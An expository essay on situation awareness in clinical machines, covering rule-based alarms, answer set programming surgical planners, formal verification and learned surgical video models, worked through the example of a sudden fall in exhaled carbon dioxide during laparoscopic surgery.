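# Machine situation awareness and unexpected events in operating rooms and other clinical settings

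## Situation awareness, unexpected events and the two kinds of system

Machines in operating rooms and intensive care units measure patients, interpret some of the measurements, and sometimes change the treatment. A person doing the same work would need situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military aviation. Anaesthetists brought it into medicine in the 1990s, and engineers have since begun to apply it to machines. As has long been true of automation, designers prepare these machines for the events they can think of or have recordings of, but other events also occur in patients.

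Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988. *Situation Awareness*, in the Neurosurgical Atlas, illustrates its three levels with a pilot coming in to land. In perception, the pilot reads the altitude and speed. In comprehension, the pilot concludes that the approach is too shallow. In projection, the pilot forecasts what will happen if nobody corrects it.

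A person can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at another. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries from gallbladder operations. In 97% of them, the primary error was a visual illusion in which the surgeon saw the common bile duct but mistook it for the cystic duct, which is the one to cut. Poor technical skill accounted for the other 3%.

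### The operating room and what a machine can read in it

The Neurosurgical Atlas describes the biopsy of a brainstem tumour in a nine-year-old boy. A surgeon and a resident operate, an anaesthesia team keeps the boy asleep and stable, an electrophysiologist monitors his nerve responses, and nurses pass instruments and keep the field sterile. Some facts, such as his weight and medical history, stay the same throughout, but his heart rate, blood pressure and depth of anaesthesia can change in seconds, and the operation itself alters the anatomy. Just before taking the tissue, the surgeon warns the anaesthesia team that work on the brainstem can upset the circulation at once, which is a projection shared by speech.

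A machine's awareness of the operating room is limited to the signals it receives. Mascagni and colleagues list endoscopic video, sound in the room, the movements of robot arms, device logs, the anaesthesia record and the patient's vital signs, and they want hospitals to capture all of these in sync. They also concede that most operating rooms are not yet technically ready for AI. A model can use the video to identify instruments and organs, recognise the current action and phase of the operation, and, most ambitiously, anticipate what comes next. Anticipation is the weakest of these abilities, and the results so far come only from retrospective tests on curated recordings.

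A machine would observe a different scene in intensive care. Patients stay for days or weeks, no endoscope shows the inside of the body, and no anaesthetist sits beside one patient throughout. Carbon dioxide monitoring is a standard of care during anaesthesia, whereas for ventilated patients in intensive care the Society of Critical Care Medicine has recommended that it be available, according to Relias Media's *End-tidal CO2 Monitoring*. Patients may also be awake enough to interfere with the equipment. Deranged Physiology's *Question 13.3*, a teaching page for intensive care doctors, mentions a patient biting down on the breathing tube among the causes of a flat carbon dioxide trace.

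### A sudden fall in exhaled carbon dioxide

In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery of the abdomen, the surgeon inflates the belly with carbon dioxide and works through small cuts, guided by a camera. A ventilator breathes for the patient. A capnograph samples gas from the breathing tube and shows how much carbon dioxide leaves the lungs at the end of each breath, typically around 35 to 40 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Suppose this reading suddenly drops.

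Carbon dioxide reaches the sensor only if the body produces it, the blood carries it to the lungs, the ventilator moves it out and the sampling line brings it to the instrument. *Clinical uses of capnography* groups the causes of a low reading by the step they affect. Four of these causes show why a clinician can conclude little from the number alone.

| Cause | What the other monitors tend to show | First response |
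|---|---|---|
| Disconnected breathing tube | Airway pressure and exhaled volume drop; blood pressure holds at first | Reconnect the tube or ventilate by hand |
| Leaking or loose sampling line | Everything else stays normal | Fix the line and leave the patient alone |
| Gas embolism (gas bubbles in the bloodstream) | Blood pressure and oxygen saturation fall | Stop the gas inflow, give pure oxygen, support the circulation |
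| Failing heart | Blood pressure falls, sometimes with a changed electrocardiogram | Treat the heart; start chest compressions if there is no pulse |

In a gas embolism, gas enters a cut vein and lodges in the right side of the heart or the arteries of the lungs. Parts of the lung then receive air but no blood, so the air comes back out with hardly any carbon dioxide in it. According to a tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, a large volume of air blocks the outflow of the right ventricle, the left side of the heart then has too little blood to pump, and the circulation collapses. *When Insufflation Goes Awry* reports that carbon dioxide embolism occurs in between 0.001% and 0.59% of keyhole operations, with a mortality of 28%.

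At the perception level of awareness, the machine has to read airway pressure, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the state of the gas pump as well as the capnograph. These values come from separate devices, often from different manufacturers. A machine connected only to the capnograph will register the fall but cannot tell which of the four causes produced it.

Comprehension means choosing among the possible causes. The two equipment faults are fairly easy to recognise once the other signals are in. An embolism and a failing heart are much harder to tell apart because both lower the blood pressure, so the machine needs either context, such as whether the surgeon is cutting near a large vein, or another sensor. Two kinds of probe can detect the gas from an embolism, though most operations use neither. *Carbon Dioxide Embolism During Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision* reports that an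 ultrasound probe in the gullet can detect as little as 0.02 millilitres of gas per kilogram of body weight, and a Doppler probe on the chest 0.05.

Clinicians use projection to judge how quickly they must act. A loose sampling line does not harm the patient. A disconnected patient has only the oxygen left in the lungs and blood, which lasts minutes, while an embolism can grow for as long as gas flows into the vein. Clinicians cope with the uncertainty partly by acting before they have a diagnosis. The action card by Gavrilovski (2020), *Falling EtCO2*, starts with telling the team, giving 100% oxygen and checking pulse and blood pressure, before moving on to the tube, the circuit, the ventilator and the sampling line.

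### What it means to call a machine aware

A machine can be situation-aware without having experiences. *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents*, a 2018 robotics paper by Dahn, Fuchs and Gross, starts from a definition that mentions consciousness and arrives at one that a programmer could test. It defines a fact about the surroundings as relevant if taking it into account changes the agent's plan for reaching its goal. In the carbon dioxide emergency, the fact that the gas pump is running is relevant, unlike the colour of the drapes. A situation is the set of relevant facts given that goal, and an agent is situation-aware if it can assemble all of them before the situation changes.

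On this account, awareness is all or nothing because one missing fact can ruin the plan, so Dahn and colleagues reject phrases such as "90% situation-aware" as meaningless. That seems too strict for clinical machines. A monitor that detects the fall but cannot explain it is still useful, and Endsley's levels can describe how far its awareness extends. Machine situation awareness is therefore best understood as a technical system carrying out her three functions, and the system's reports and actions are the evidence that it does so.

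The more useful part of the paper concerns loss of awareness. An agent can never establish from the inside that it has every relevant fact, since there may be one it has never represented. It can, however, discover that something is missing. Dahn and colleagues have the agent predict the next situation and compare the prediction with what then happens. They call a mismatch surprise, and they count the agent as aware at time $t-1$ only if

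$$\hat{R}^{\,t}_{\min} \subseteq R^{\,t}_{\text{complete}}$$

The left side is the set of relevant facts that the agent predicted at $t-1$ for time $t$. The right side is its complete representation at time $t$. If a predicted fact is missing from the representation, either the agent's model was wrong or its information was incomplete. A machine that predicted exhaled carbon dioxide would stay at 35 mmHg and now measures 18 has lost awareness in this sense, whatever the cause, and could respond by gathering more information.

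The researchers tested the idea on a robot arm that shared a task with a person, each pressing coloured buttons that stood for work steps. The robot planned as if it were alone. When the person took a shortcut, the outcome contradicted the robot's prediction, and the robot added a rule to account for it from a pool the researchers had written in advance. The method for detecting surprise was general, but the repair still depended on what the designers had thought of. The paper presents this as a first demonstration and gives no success rates.

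The paper acknowledges that the measure works only in hindsight and that facts outside the agent's representation cannot surprise the agent. Under the formula, an agent that predicts nothing always passes, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A machine may therefore raise no alarm because it predicted very little.

### How often operations go wrong

Published rates of unexpected events range from about 2% of operations to more than a third of patients, and most of that variation comes from differences in who recorded events and what they counted. *NAP7 Activity Survey*, by Kane and Kursumovic, covers 24,172 anaesthetics in Britain's National Health Service. Anaesthetists recorded complications from a list of events that could cause serious harm, and at least one occurred in 1 case in 18. Gawria, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve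 Postoperative Care*, used a broader definition. Directly after each operation, the surgical and anaesthesia teams recorded any deviation from the ideal course between first incision and closure. Events occurred in 610 of 2,520 patients (24%), and about one event in five was severe. In newborns and young infants, a European study cited in *Epidemiology, Morbidity and Mortality Associated With Anesthesia in Early Life* found critical events that needed intervention in 35.2% of cases.

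*Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024) found adverse events in 38.0% of surgical patients in 11 US hospitals, but that figure covers the whole hospital stay. Of those events, 26.1% occurred in operating rooms and 13.0% in intensive care units.

The figure of roughly 2% that Mascagni and colleagues quote is probably far too low. Gawria and colleagues compare their own 17% for events of surgical origin with the 1.9% that an earlier team extracted from the charts of abdominal operations. Their own count is also incomplete. Instrument failure made up only 1.5% of the events that staff reported, against an incidence of 15% in a study that used audio and video recorders. Events that nobody wrote down are also missing from the training examples of any machine that learns from hospital records.

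The British survey also gives figures for the carbon dioxide emergency: 30 cardiac arrests, 19 ventilator disconnections and 4 embolisms of any kind among 20,996 non-obstetric cases. A machine that had to choose between disconnection and embolism, and always chose disconnection, would have been right in 19 of 23 cases but would have missed all 4 embolisms.

### Foreseen events, changed forms and unforeseen events

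Events can be unexpected in several ways. Some are foreseen, meaning that the system's rules or training data cover them but nobody knows in advance when they will happen. Every ventilator designer knows, for example, that a tube will come loose sometime. Anaesthetists have written plans for many such events. The handbook of the Association of Anaesthetists (2019) has numbered guidelines for massive blood loss, a patient on fire, and failure of the mains oxygen or electricity.

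A changed form is a foreseen event that looks different from the version in the rules or the data. The handbook's card on embolism, *Circulatory embolus*, lists decreased exhaled carbon dioxide as one of the signs. *A portent of catastrophic carbon dioxide embolism in laparoscopic hepatectomy* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 65-year-old man whose blood pressure fell abruptly from 120/70 to 75/50 mmHg during keyhole liver surgery, while his oxygen saturation fell from 100% to 85%. His exhaled carbon dioxide stayed between 36 and 43 mmHg, so the resident did not at first consider an embolism. A blood sample then showed 101 mmHg of carbon dioxide in his arteries, far above the level in his breath. The team stopped the gas and gave pure oxygen and adrenaline, and he was stable after ten minutes. The embolism is likely rather than proven, because the report describes no ultrasound of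 the heart and the diagnosis rests on the gap between the arterial and exhaled levels and on ruling out other causes.

Other patients have differed from the card in other ways. In *Massive Carbon Dioxide Embolism During Laparoscopic Liver Resection*, exhaled carbon dioxide jumped from 30 to 50 mmHg. *An abrupt decrease in arterial blood pressure may predict a high level* cites a patient whose level climbed from 35 to 58 mmHg and then dropped to 18. A machine that predicted only exhaled carbon dioxide would have detected nothing unexpected in Li's patient. If it had also predicted blood pressure, it would have detected that something was wrong, though not what.

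An event is unforeseen for a given system if it is in neither the system's rules nor its training data. Suppose a monitoring system built entirely on operating room rules and recordings is moved to intensive care. Doctors there sometimes carry out an apnoea test, in which they deliberately suspend ventilation to see whether a patient who may be brain dead starts to breathe. The carbon dioxide trace goes flat. The system has no category for the test, and its nearest category, a disconnected tube, calls for restoring ventilation, which the doctors are trying to avoid. The test is unforeseen for the system but routine for the doctors, and Deranged Physiology lists it among the standard causes of a flat trace.

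Malignant hyperthermia is a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs, in which the muscles overheat the body. Whether it counts as a foreseen event would depend on the kind of system. The handbook has a guideline for it, so anyone writing rules for an anaesthesia machine would include it. The British survey recorded no case among its 20,996, with an upper confidence limit of 1.8 per 10,000, so a system that learned only from a collection of that kind would have no example of it.

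### Written rules, fitted parameters and the power to act

The two kinds of system differ mainly in where their behaviour comes from. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, models or logic that determine it. A rule for the carbon dioxide emergency might be to suspect an embolism if exhaled carbon dioxide drops sharply while airway pressure is normal, blood pressure is falling and the gas pump is running. Some systems store such rules as simple thresholds. Others use formal languages such as answer set programming, in which a program searches for conclusions consistent with all the rules. In a learned system, behaviour depends on parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels experts gave to past cases, without anyone writing a condition for an embolism.

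Rule-based and learned systems tend to fail differently when they meet an event they weren't designed or trained for. A rule does nothing when its conditions aren't met, so the embolism rule above would have done nothing for Li's patient. A learned classifier usually returns one of the answers it was trained to give, however strange the input, unless its designers add something like a novelty score, which measures how much the input differs from the training data.

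Many systems combine written rules with learned parts. Mascagni and colleagues give the example of EndoDigest, which makes short video records of the critical moments of an operation. A neural network recognises the phase of the surgery, and a written rule then locates the event. The distinction between the two kinds is not exact, because people often choose a rule's threshold by looking at data, and a learned system depends on human decisions about what to label.

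How much a system may do is a separate matter. An advising system informs a person, who decides. Mascagni and colleagues place current surgical AI in this category, describing it as technology that estimates information and leaves decisions to people. A system that acts under supervision changes something in the world while a person watches and can intervene. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-guided, supervised positioning of a heart valve in a phantom, an artificial model of the anatomy. It also describes an orthopaedic robot that uses camera images to track the surgeon's tool and physically resists when the tool crosses a set boundary. This robot would be an advising system if it only displayed the tracking data on a screen, but it applies force to the surgeon's hand. A system that acts alone doesn't need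 a command for each change. For example, closed-loop controllers measure a patient variable and adjust the treatment accordingly, within limits that people set.

In the carbon dioxide emergency, an advisory system would display "possible gas embolism", a supervised system might close the gas valve once the anaesthetist agrees, and an autonomous system would close it at once. The autonomous system is the fastest, but if the real fault was a loose sampling line, closing the valve deflates the abdomen and the surgeon loses the view, perhaps with a vessel only partly clipped. A person has a chance to catch wrong advice before acting on it, although automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence, makes this less likely than it seems. Penza and colleagues therefore want robotic assistants to identify situations in which there is too little information to support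 guidance or control.

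## Rule-based systems: how they reason and what can be proved about them

The simplest rule-based system in an operating room is a threshold alarm, which compares one measurement with one limit. More complex systems adjust a drug dose, infer which stage an operation has reached, or plan a robot's next movements. People wrote the conditions in each of these systems, so an engineer can work out what the system will do in a given state and can sometimes prove it.

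### Alarms and interlocks

A threshold alarm sounds when a measurement stays beyond a limit for a set time, for example when exhaled carbon dioxide stays below 25 mmHg for 15 seconds. With a shorter delay, the alarm detects a disconnected tube sooner but also sounds when the patient coughs or a nurse moves the sampling line. The alarm covers only the perception level of awareness, wherever the designer sets the limit.

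Simple alarm limits are unreliable because a blood pressure that is normal for one patient can be low for another. In *A Pervasive Computing System for the Operating Room of the Future*, Agarwal, Joshi and colleagues attribute the many false and missed alarms of early monitoring systems to their neglect of clinical context, such as the patient's history and the drugs already given. On a busy ward, such errors add up to a heavy alarm burden.

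An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of settings. Modern anaesthesia machines link the controls for nitrous oxide and oxygen, so that turning up the nitrous oxide cannot push the share of oxygen below roughly 25%. The link is very reliable because it works without any understanding of the situation, but it protects the patient only if the oxygen pipe contains oxygen. If a builder has crossed the hospital's gas pipes, the link keeps the two flows in proportion while the patient suffocates, and only a separate oxygen analyser would detect the error.

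### Controllers that adjust a dose within limits

A common design of closed-loop controller computes the dose rate $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between measurement and target:

$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt},\qquad 0\le u(t)\le u_{\max}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants $K$ set the weight of each, and $u_{\max}$ caps the dose. In trials of closed-loop anaesthesia, the measurement is usually an index of brain activity and the treatment is a sleep-inducing drug. Designers typically add further rules, such as capping the total dose or holding the last rate while the signal is poor.

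These limits bound the dose, but the equation doesn't represent the reason for the error. Suppose a controller maintains blood pressure with a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and the patient starts to bleed. The controller raises the dose and keeps the pressure on target, so the pressure alarm stays silent until the dose reaches its cap. By then the patient may have lost a lot of blood. An alarm on the rising dose would have revealed the bleeding earlier, but a designer would have had to think of adding one.

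### Inferring the situation from events

Agarwal and colleagues built a three-tier system that combines many signals into a description of what is happening. The lowest tier reads the patient monitors and the radio tags on staff and medicines. The middle tier turns these readings into simple medical events, such as high blood pressure. The top tier uses 27 rules to combine the simple events with the patient's history and infer events such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart.

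The rules use graded categories instead of sharp limits, so a blood pressure can belong partly to "low" and partly to "normal". They also use the order of events. Under one rule, if the system has already detected a tension pneumothorax, and the blood pressure is low but rising and the heart rate is high but falling, it infers that somebody has released the trapped air. Without the earlier detection, the same readings could mean several other things.

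Agarwal and colleagues tested the rules on a computer-controlled mannequin that simulated a wounded soldier, using five patient profiles. The system detected more than 90% of occurrences for most events. It did worse on blood loss and fluid infusion because the mannequin did not supply all the measurements needed to detect them. Detection took from a few seconds to 56 seconds, and the longer delays would be dangerous if gas were entering a vein. The researchers acknowledge that the data set was small and that adding rules may cause new false alarms.

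Other researchers start from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Katić's doctoral thesis, *Situation Interpretation for knowledge- and model based Laparoscopic Surgery* (2016), presents one with 150 concepts and 30 relations. The ontology describes each activity in an operation by an instrument, an action and a body part, such as a grasper grasping the stomach. Katić's rules infer that a new phase has begun if the surgical plan allows the transition and an activity typical of the new phase has occurred. He obtained these rules by having surgeons explain the operation, then explaining it back to them so they could correct his mistakes.

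Katić tested the rules on hand-made annotations, rather than sensor data, from 11 pancreas operations and 5 adrenal gland removals. Recognition was good at first but deteriorated quickly when he corrupted a share of the activities to imitate faulty sensors. A learned classifier lost much less accuracy because it used every activity instead of depending on a few telling ones. But it struggled with three short phases for which it had few examples, whereas the rules could recognise all the phases. Rules therefore have an advantage for rare events that experts can describe, provided that the activities are detected reliably.

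One of Katić's rule languages was monotonic, meaning that a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. After the system inferred that the surgeon was freeing the tissue, no rule could cancel that conclusion when the next phase began, so a separate program had to delete it. Unexpected events are awkward to handle in such a language because they often make an earlier conclusion false.

### A surgical planner that recovers from failures

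*Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework that can revise its conclusions. It controls a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, which has to put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. The team made this surgical training exercise harder. Some rings have to pass from one arm to the other, some are stuck on the wrong peg, and some target pegs are occupied.

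The planner uses answer set programming. People write down what each action requires and what it changes. For example, an arm can grasp a ring only if it is at the ring, and afterwards the ring is in its hand. They also specify constraints, such as not placing a ring on an occupied peg, and the goal of having every reachable ring on its own peg. A camera supplies the current facts. The solver then searches for the shortest sequence of permitted actions that leads from those facts to the goal, so nobody has to script the sequence.

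Answer set programming is non-monotonic, so new facts can cancel earlier conclusions. *Towards inductive learning of surgical task knowledge* (Meli, Fiorini and Sridharan, 2020) describes its two kinds of negation. Strict negation, $\neg a$, holds if the program can derive that $a$ is false. Default negation, "not $a$", holds as long as the program cannot derive that $a$ is true. A planner can therefore treat a peg as free by default and drop that assumption when the camera detects a ring on it.

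A second module turns each planned action into a movement. It uses dynamic movement primitives, equations that reproduce the shape of a demonstrated movement between new end points:

$$\tau\dot{v}=K(g-x)-Dv-K(g-x_0)s+Kf(s),\qquad \tau\dot{x}=v$$

Here $x$ is the position of the gripper, $v$ its scaled velocity, $x_0$ the start, $g$ the goal and $\tau$ the time scale. The term with $K$ and $g-x$ pulls the gripper towards the goal like a spring, and $D$ damps the motion. The function $f$ encodes the shape of the demonstrated motion. As $s$ decays from 1 towards 0, the influence of $f$ fades and the spring term brings the gripper to the goal, even if the goal has moved. The team fitted $f$ to 15 runs of the exercise by three people. The framework is therefore strictly a hybrid system, but its decisions come from written rules.

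The situation awareness module checks for different failures depending on the current action. When an arm is moving towards a ring, the module checks whether the camera can still find the ring. When the arm is carrying a ring to a peg, the module checks whether the ring has fallen or the peg is occupied. It infers a fall when the distance between ring and arm exceeds a threshold. It then interrupts the movement and sends the current facts to the planner, which computes a new plan from them without needing the cause of the fall.

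A human supervisor can follow the detected facts and the planned actions while the robot works, but Ginesi and colleagues describe no condition under which the robot calls the supervisor or hands over control. If no action is possible, the planning algorithm returns "unsatisfiable" and ends.

The team demonstrated the framework in three arrangements of rings and pegs. In one, the robot failed to grasp the yellow ring and planned a second attempt. In another, rings occupied the coloured pegs, and the solver temporarily moved one ring to a grey peg, a solution nobody had programmed. In the third, both arms worked at once. Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in the basic runs and 1.78 seconds in the hardest case, where all four rings had to change arms. When the solver also had to optimise the plan, the hardest case took 8.64 seconds, which would be too slow for responding to a bleeding vessel.

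These demonstrations are good evidence that a planner can improvise a response, but they do not show that it can recognise an event nobody listed, because people had written every failure condition in advance. Ginesi and colleagues give no success rate over repeated runs and leave measuring the reaction time to failures for future work. They used a depth camera because a surgical endoscope was not precise enough, so the system was still far from working inside a patient.

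### Learning the rules that people left out

Meli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect complete knowledge in advance, since anatomy varies between patients and can change during an operation. They therefore removed some rules from the ring program and used inductive logic programming to recover them from examples. This method starts from the remaining rules and searches for the smallest set of additional rules that permits the actions people marked as correct and excludes those they marked as impossible.

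From one annotated human demonstration, the program learned when each action is possible and three of the five missing prohibitions. It could not learn the ban on moving to an occupied peg, because the coloured pegs were always free, or the ban on approaching a ring with a closed gripper, because the demonstration contained no failures. It learned both after the team added three runs by the robot, which included an occupied peg and a failed transfer. Learning everything from scratch took about 51 seconds, and the resulting rules produced a correct plan in a difficult simulated arrangement.

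Learned rules therefore have the same gaps as the examples they were learned from. They can also differ subtly from what people intended. In the original program, an arm could not move to a peg while both arms held the same ring. In the learned version, it could not move there while the other arm was at the transfer point with its gripper closed. The two rules have the same effect after a normal transfer, but the learned rule would also block the arm if the other gripper had closed without catching a ring. An engineer can at least notice this by reading the rule.

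Later work extended the method. In *Inductive learning of answer set programs for autonomous surgical task planning*, Meli and Fiorini (2021) report that learned rules outperformed hand-written ones in 1,000 simulated scenarios, notably in planning time. In *Inductive learning of surgical task knowledge from intra-operative expert feedback*, Meli, Bombieri and colleagues had a user correct the system while it performed the training task. Both studies used a task with rings and pegs, where the relevant concepts are few and well known. A program with no concept of gas in a vein could not learn a rule about it until people supplied that concept.

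### The carbon dioxide rule in three events

The rule for suspecting a gas embolism takes two lines in the notation of answer set programming, where `:-` means "if" and `T` is the time:

```
disconnected(T) :- pressure_lost(T), volume_lost(T).
suspect_embolism(T) :- pump_on(T), co2_fall(T), bp_fall(T), not disconnected(T).
```

Suppose `co2_fall` means a drop of at least 10 mmHg within two minutes and `bp_fall` a drop of at least 20% in the same time. The first line infers a disconnected tube from the loss of airway pressure and exhaled volume. The second flags a possible embolism if the gas pump is running, both values have fallen and there is no sign of a disconnection. If the airway pressure sensor fails, the program cannot infer a disconnection, so the default negation holds and the program may flag an embolism by mistake. Strict negation would require proof that the tube is connected,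 but a broken sensor could then hide a real embolism, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

The rule determines what the system concludes. A condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, can specify what it must then do:

$$\mathbf{G}\big[(\text{pump}\wedge\text{fall}_{\mathrm{CO_2}}\wedge\text{fall}_{\mathrm{BP}}\wedge\neg\text{disc})\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,\text{closed}\big]$$

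The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}$ means "at some moment within the next five seconds". The variable $\text{disc}$ is true when the first rule has inferred a disconnection. Whenever the four conditions hold, the gas valve must close within five seconds and stay closed for a minute. Without the second $\mathbf{G}$, a valve that closed for an instant and reopened would satisfy the requirement.

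The rule works as intended in a foreseen event. For example, if exhaled carbon dioxide drops from 36 to 18 mmHg and blood pressure falls by a third while airway pressure is normal and the pump is running, the system flags a suspected embolism and closes the valve. If a late reading then shows a disconnected tube, the system withdraws its conclusion, but the valve has already closed.

Using the changed form, the system would not have suspected an embolism in Li's patient, whose exhaled carbon dioxide stayed almost constant. The temporal condition would still have been satisfied, because it requires action only when all four conditions hold. A system can therefore meet its specification while an embolism goes untreated. Without the carbon dioxide condition, the system would have suspected his embolism, but it would also close the valve in many operations where nothing was wrong with the gas,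 because bleeding and many anaesthetic drugs also lower blood pressure.

The apnoea test in intensive care shows that an unforeseen event can also trigger the wrong rule. No gas pump is running, so the embolism rule stays inactive, but airway pressure and exhaled volume are lost, so the system uses the first rule to infer a disconnected tube. A designer who knows about the test can easily fix this by adding "not apnoea_test(T)" to the rule and giving doctors a button to announce the test.

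### What formal verification proves

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a system satisfies a stated property in every situation its model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. An engineer describes the controller as a set of states and transitions, adds a model of the patient and the devices, and writes the property in temporal logic. A program then either explores all reachable states or constructs a proof. If the property can fail, the program may return a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

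The result is always conditional:

$$(A_{\text{patient}}\wedge A_{\text{sensors}}\wedge A_{\text{devices}})\rightarrow\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the property and each $A$ is a set of assumptions. For the gas valve, an engineer could prove that the command to close always arrives within five seconds of the four conditions becoming true. The proof would require assumptions about the processor, the network and the valve, and it would rule out dangers such as another task delaying the command.

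However, the proof covers measured values, not the patient's actual condition. A blood pressure cuff usually takes a reading only every few minutes, so it may detect a fall in pressure long after it happens. A catheter in an artery measures continuously and would make the assumption about sensors much more plausible. Closing the valve also does not remove the gas already in the abdomen, which remains under pressure and can keep entering a vein until it escapes. An engineer would need a model of how gas enters the vein and how the body responds to prove that the system limits the size of an embolism. Any model in which an embolism always lowers exhaled carbon dioxide would have been wrong for Li's patient.

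The same limit applies to the guarantees of a logic planner. Meli and colleagues argue that logic-based methods inherently guarantee correctness, which is true of the reasoning. The ring planner will never plan to put a ring on a peg that is occupied according to its facts. But Ginesi and colleagues report occasional vision errors caused by the lighting and the small size of the set-up, and if the camera misses a ring, the planner can put another ring on an occupied peg without any fault in its logic. The proof is still valuable because engineers then know that any remaining failure must come from the assumptions or the choice of property.

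### Incomplete lists and safe states

The main objection to rule-based systems is that no list of conditions is complete. The computer scientist John McCarthy called a version of this the qualification problem: one can always think of another circumstance in which an action would not have its usual effect.

Designers can extend the list of situations that a rule-based system recognises. *Transferable situation recognition system for scenario-independent context-aware surgical assistance systems* (Junger, Kücherer and colleagues, 2024) describes a modular system built for this purpose. In its gallbladder scenario, the system reads data from the gas pump and can report a complication. It fully met 28 of 30 software requirements, but the developer assessed it on simulated or stored data, and the requirements did not cover how accurately it recognises events. An operation unlike those already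 covered may still need new sensors, process models and rules, and experts have to add any new functions.

A program can detect some gaps in its own knowledge. In *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (2022), a robot that cannot find any consistent answer treats this as a sign that its knowledge is incomplete or contains an error. This warning is useful, but it does not cover the more dangerous gaps, in which the program finds a consistent answer that is wrong. In the apnoea test, for example, the wrong answer "disconnected tube" is consistent with the readings.

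Defenders of rules can reply that designers can list the conditions under which a system may continue, and have it enter a safe state whenever one of them fails, without having to identify every danger. The gas pump might run only while blood pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide are near their earlier values and all sensors are working. The blood pressure of Li's patient would have been enough to stop the pump. An engineer can also prove, without listing possible causes, that the system always reaches the safe state when a condition fails.

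I find no decisive answer to the objection in this reply, but it is a strong one wherever stopping is harmless.

Under this reply, the pump would stop in many uneventful operations, because blood pressure often changes during surgery for ordinary reasons. The reply also fails for events that leave every listed value normal, such as the bleeding that a blood pressure controller masks.

The bigger difficulty is that many clinical devices have no harmless way to stop.

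| Device | What happens if it stops | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pump giving an opioid for pain | Pain returns, but the patient keeps breathing | None needed for a while |
| Gas pump in keyhole surgery | The surgeon gradually loses the view, perhaps with a vessel half clipped | Warn the surgeon first, if there is time |
| Drug infusion supporting blood pressure | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Hold the last dose and call the anaesthetist |
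| Ventilator | The patient runs out of oxygen within minutes | Switch to a fixed breathing pattern and sound an alarm |
| Robot arm compressing a bleeding vessel | Bleeding resumes if the arm lets go | Hold position and force, and call the surgeon |

For the last three devices, the fallback is a treatment, and it can be the wrong one. Continuing the last dose is dangerous if that dose caused the problem. A fixed breathing pattern suits most ventilated patients but invalidates an apnoea test. Choosing a suitable fallback requires some understanding of the situation, which the system lacks when an unforeseen event occurs.

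Designers can reduce this difficulty by choosing a fallback for each device and each phase of an operation in advance, when there is time to consult clinicians. Most of these fallbacks include calling a person, which only works if that person is nearby and the device keeps the patient stable until they take over. To prove that such a fallback is safe, an engineer therefore has to assume a maximum human response time, in addition to the assumptions about the patient and the sensors.

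## Learned and hybrid systems: how they perceive, reason and detect the unfamiliar

Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a gallbladder in a video image, because its colour and shape differ between patients and smoke or blood can hide half of it. Engineers therefore fit a model to images that surgeons have labelled. With more data, the same approach produces models that describe a scene in words or move a robot. But the model is fitted only to its examples, so its output for an event unlike any of them may be arbitrary. Designers need another way to detect such events.

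### From video to labels

A video frame is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers, and each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns such as the tip of an instrument. Near the end, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features, $h$. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write the last step as

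$$z=Wh+b,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each class $c$ has a score $z_c$, called a logit. The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. During training, a program compares these numbers with the surgeon's label and adjusts the weights in all layers so that the correct class gets a higher value next time.

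Engineers add different components to this core depending on the kind of label. A phase label such as "clipping and cutting" applies to a whole frame, but a single frame is often ambiguous. A grasper holds the gallbladder in several phases, for example, so a second network combines the features of successive frames. To find tools, a detector proposes boxes and classifies the contents of each. For anatomy, where the outline matters, a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. *Decoding the Surgical Scene* (Henriques, Hoxha and colleagues, 2025) lists among the difficulties smoke, blood and severe data imbalance, in which common actions fill the training set and rare ones hardly occur.

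### From labels to a scene graph

A scene graph records which instrument is touching which organ, which a list such as "grasper, hook, gallbladder, liver" does not. Its nodes are people, instruments and body parts, and its edges are the relations between them. Each edge forms a triplet with the two nodes it connects, such as ⟨grasper, retracting, gallbladder⟩.

Henriques and colleagues describe the usual way to build the graph. The detector or segmentation network supplies the nodes, each with a class, a position and visual features. A graph neural network then updates each node using the features of its neighbours, so a hook next to a duct ends up with different features from a hook in mid-air. A classifier examines pairs of nodes and assigns each pair a relation or none. Many systems also link the graph to the graphs of earlier frames, because a still image doesn't show whether a hook is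 approaching the tissue or leaving it.

Once a graph exists, a written condition can be very short. In *Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms*, Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) infer a breach of sterility from a triplet in which the surgeon touches a non-sterile tool. In the carbon dioxide emergency, the triplet ⟨hook, cutting, hepatic vein⟩ would add context that no vital sign provides.

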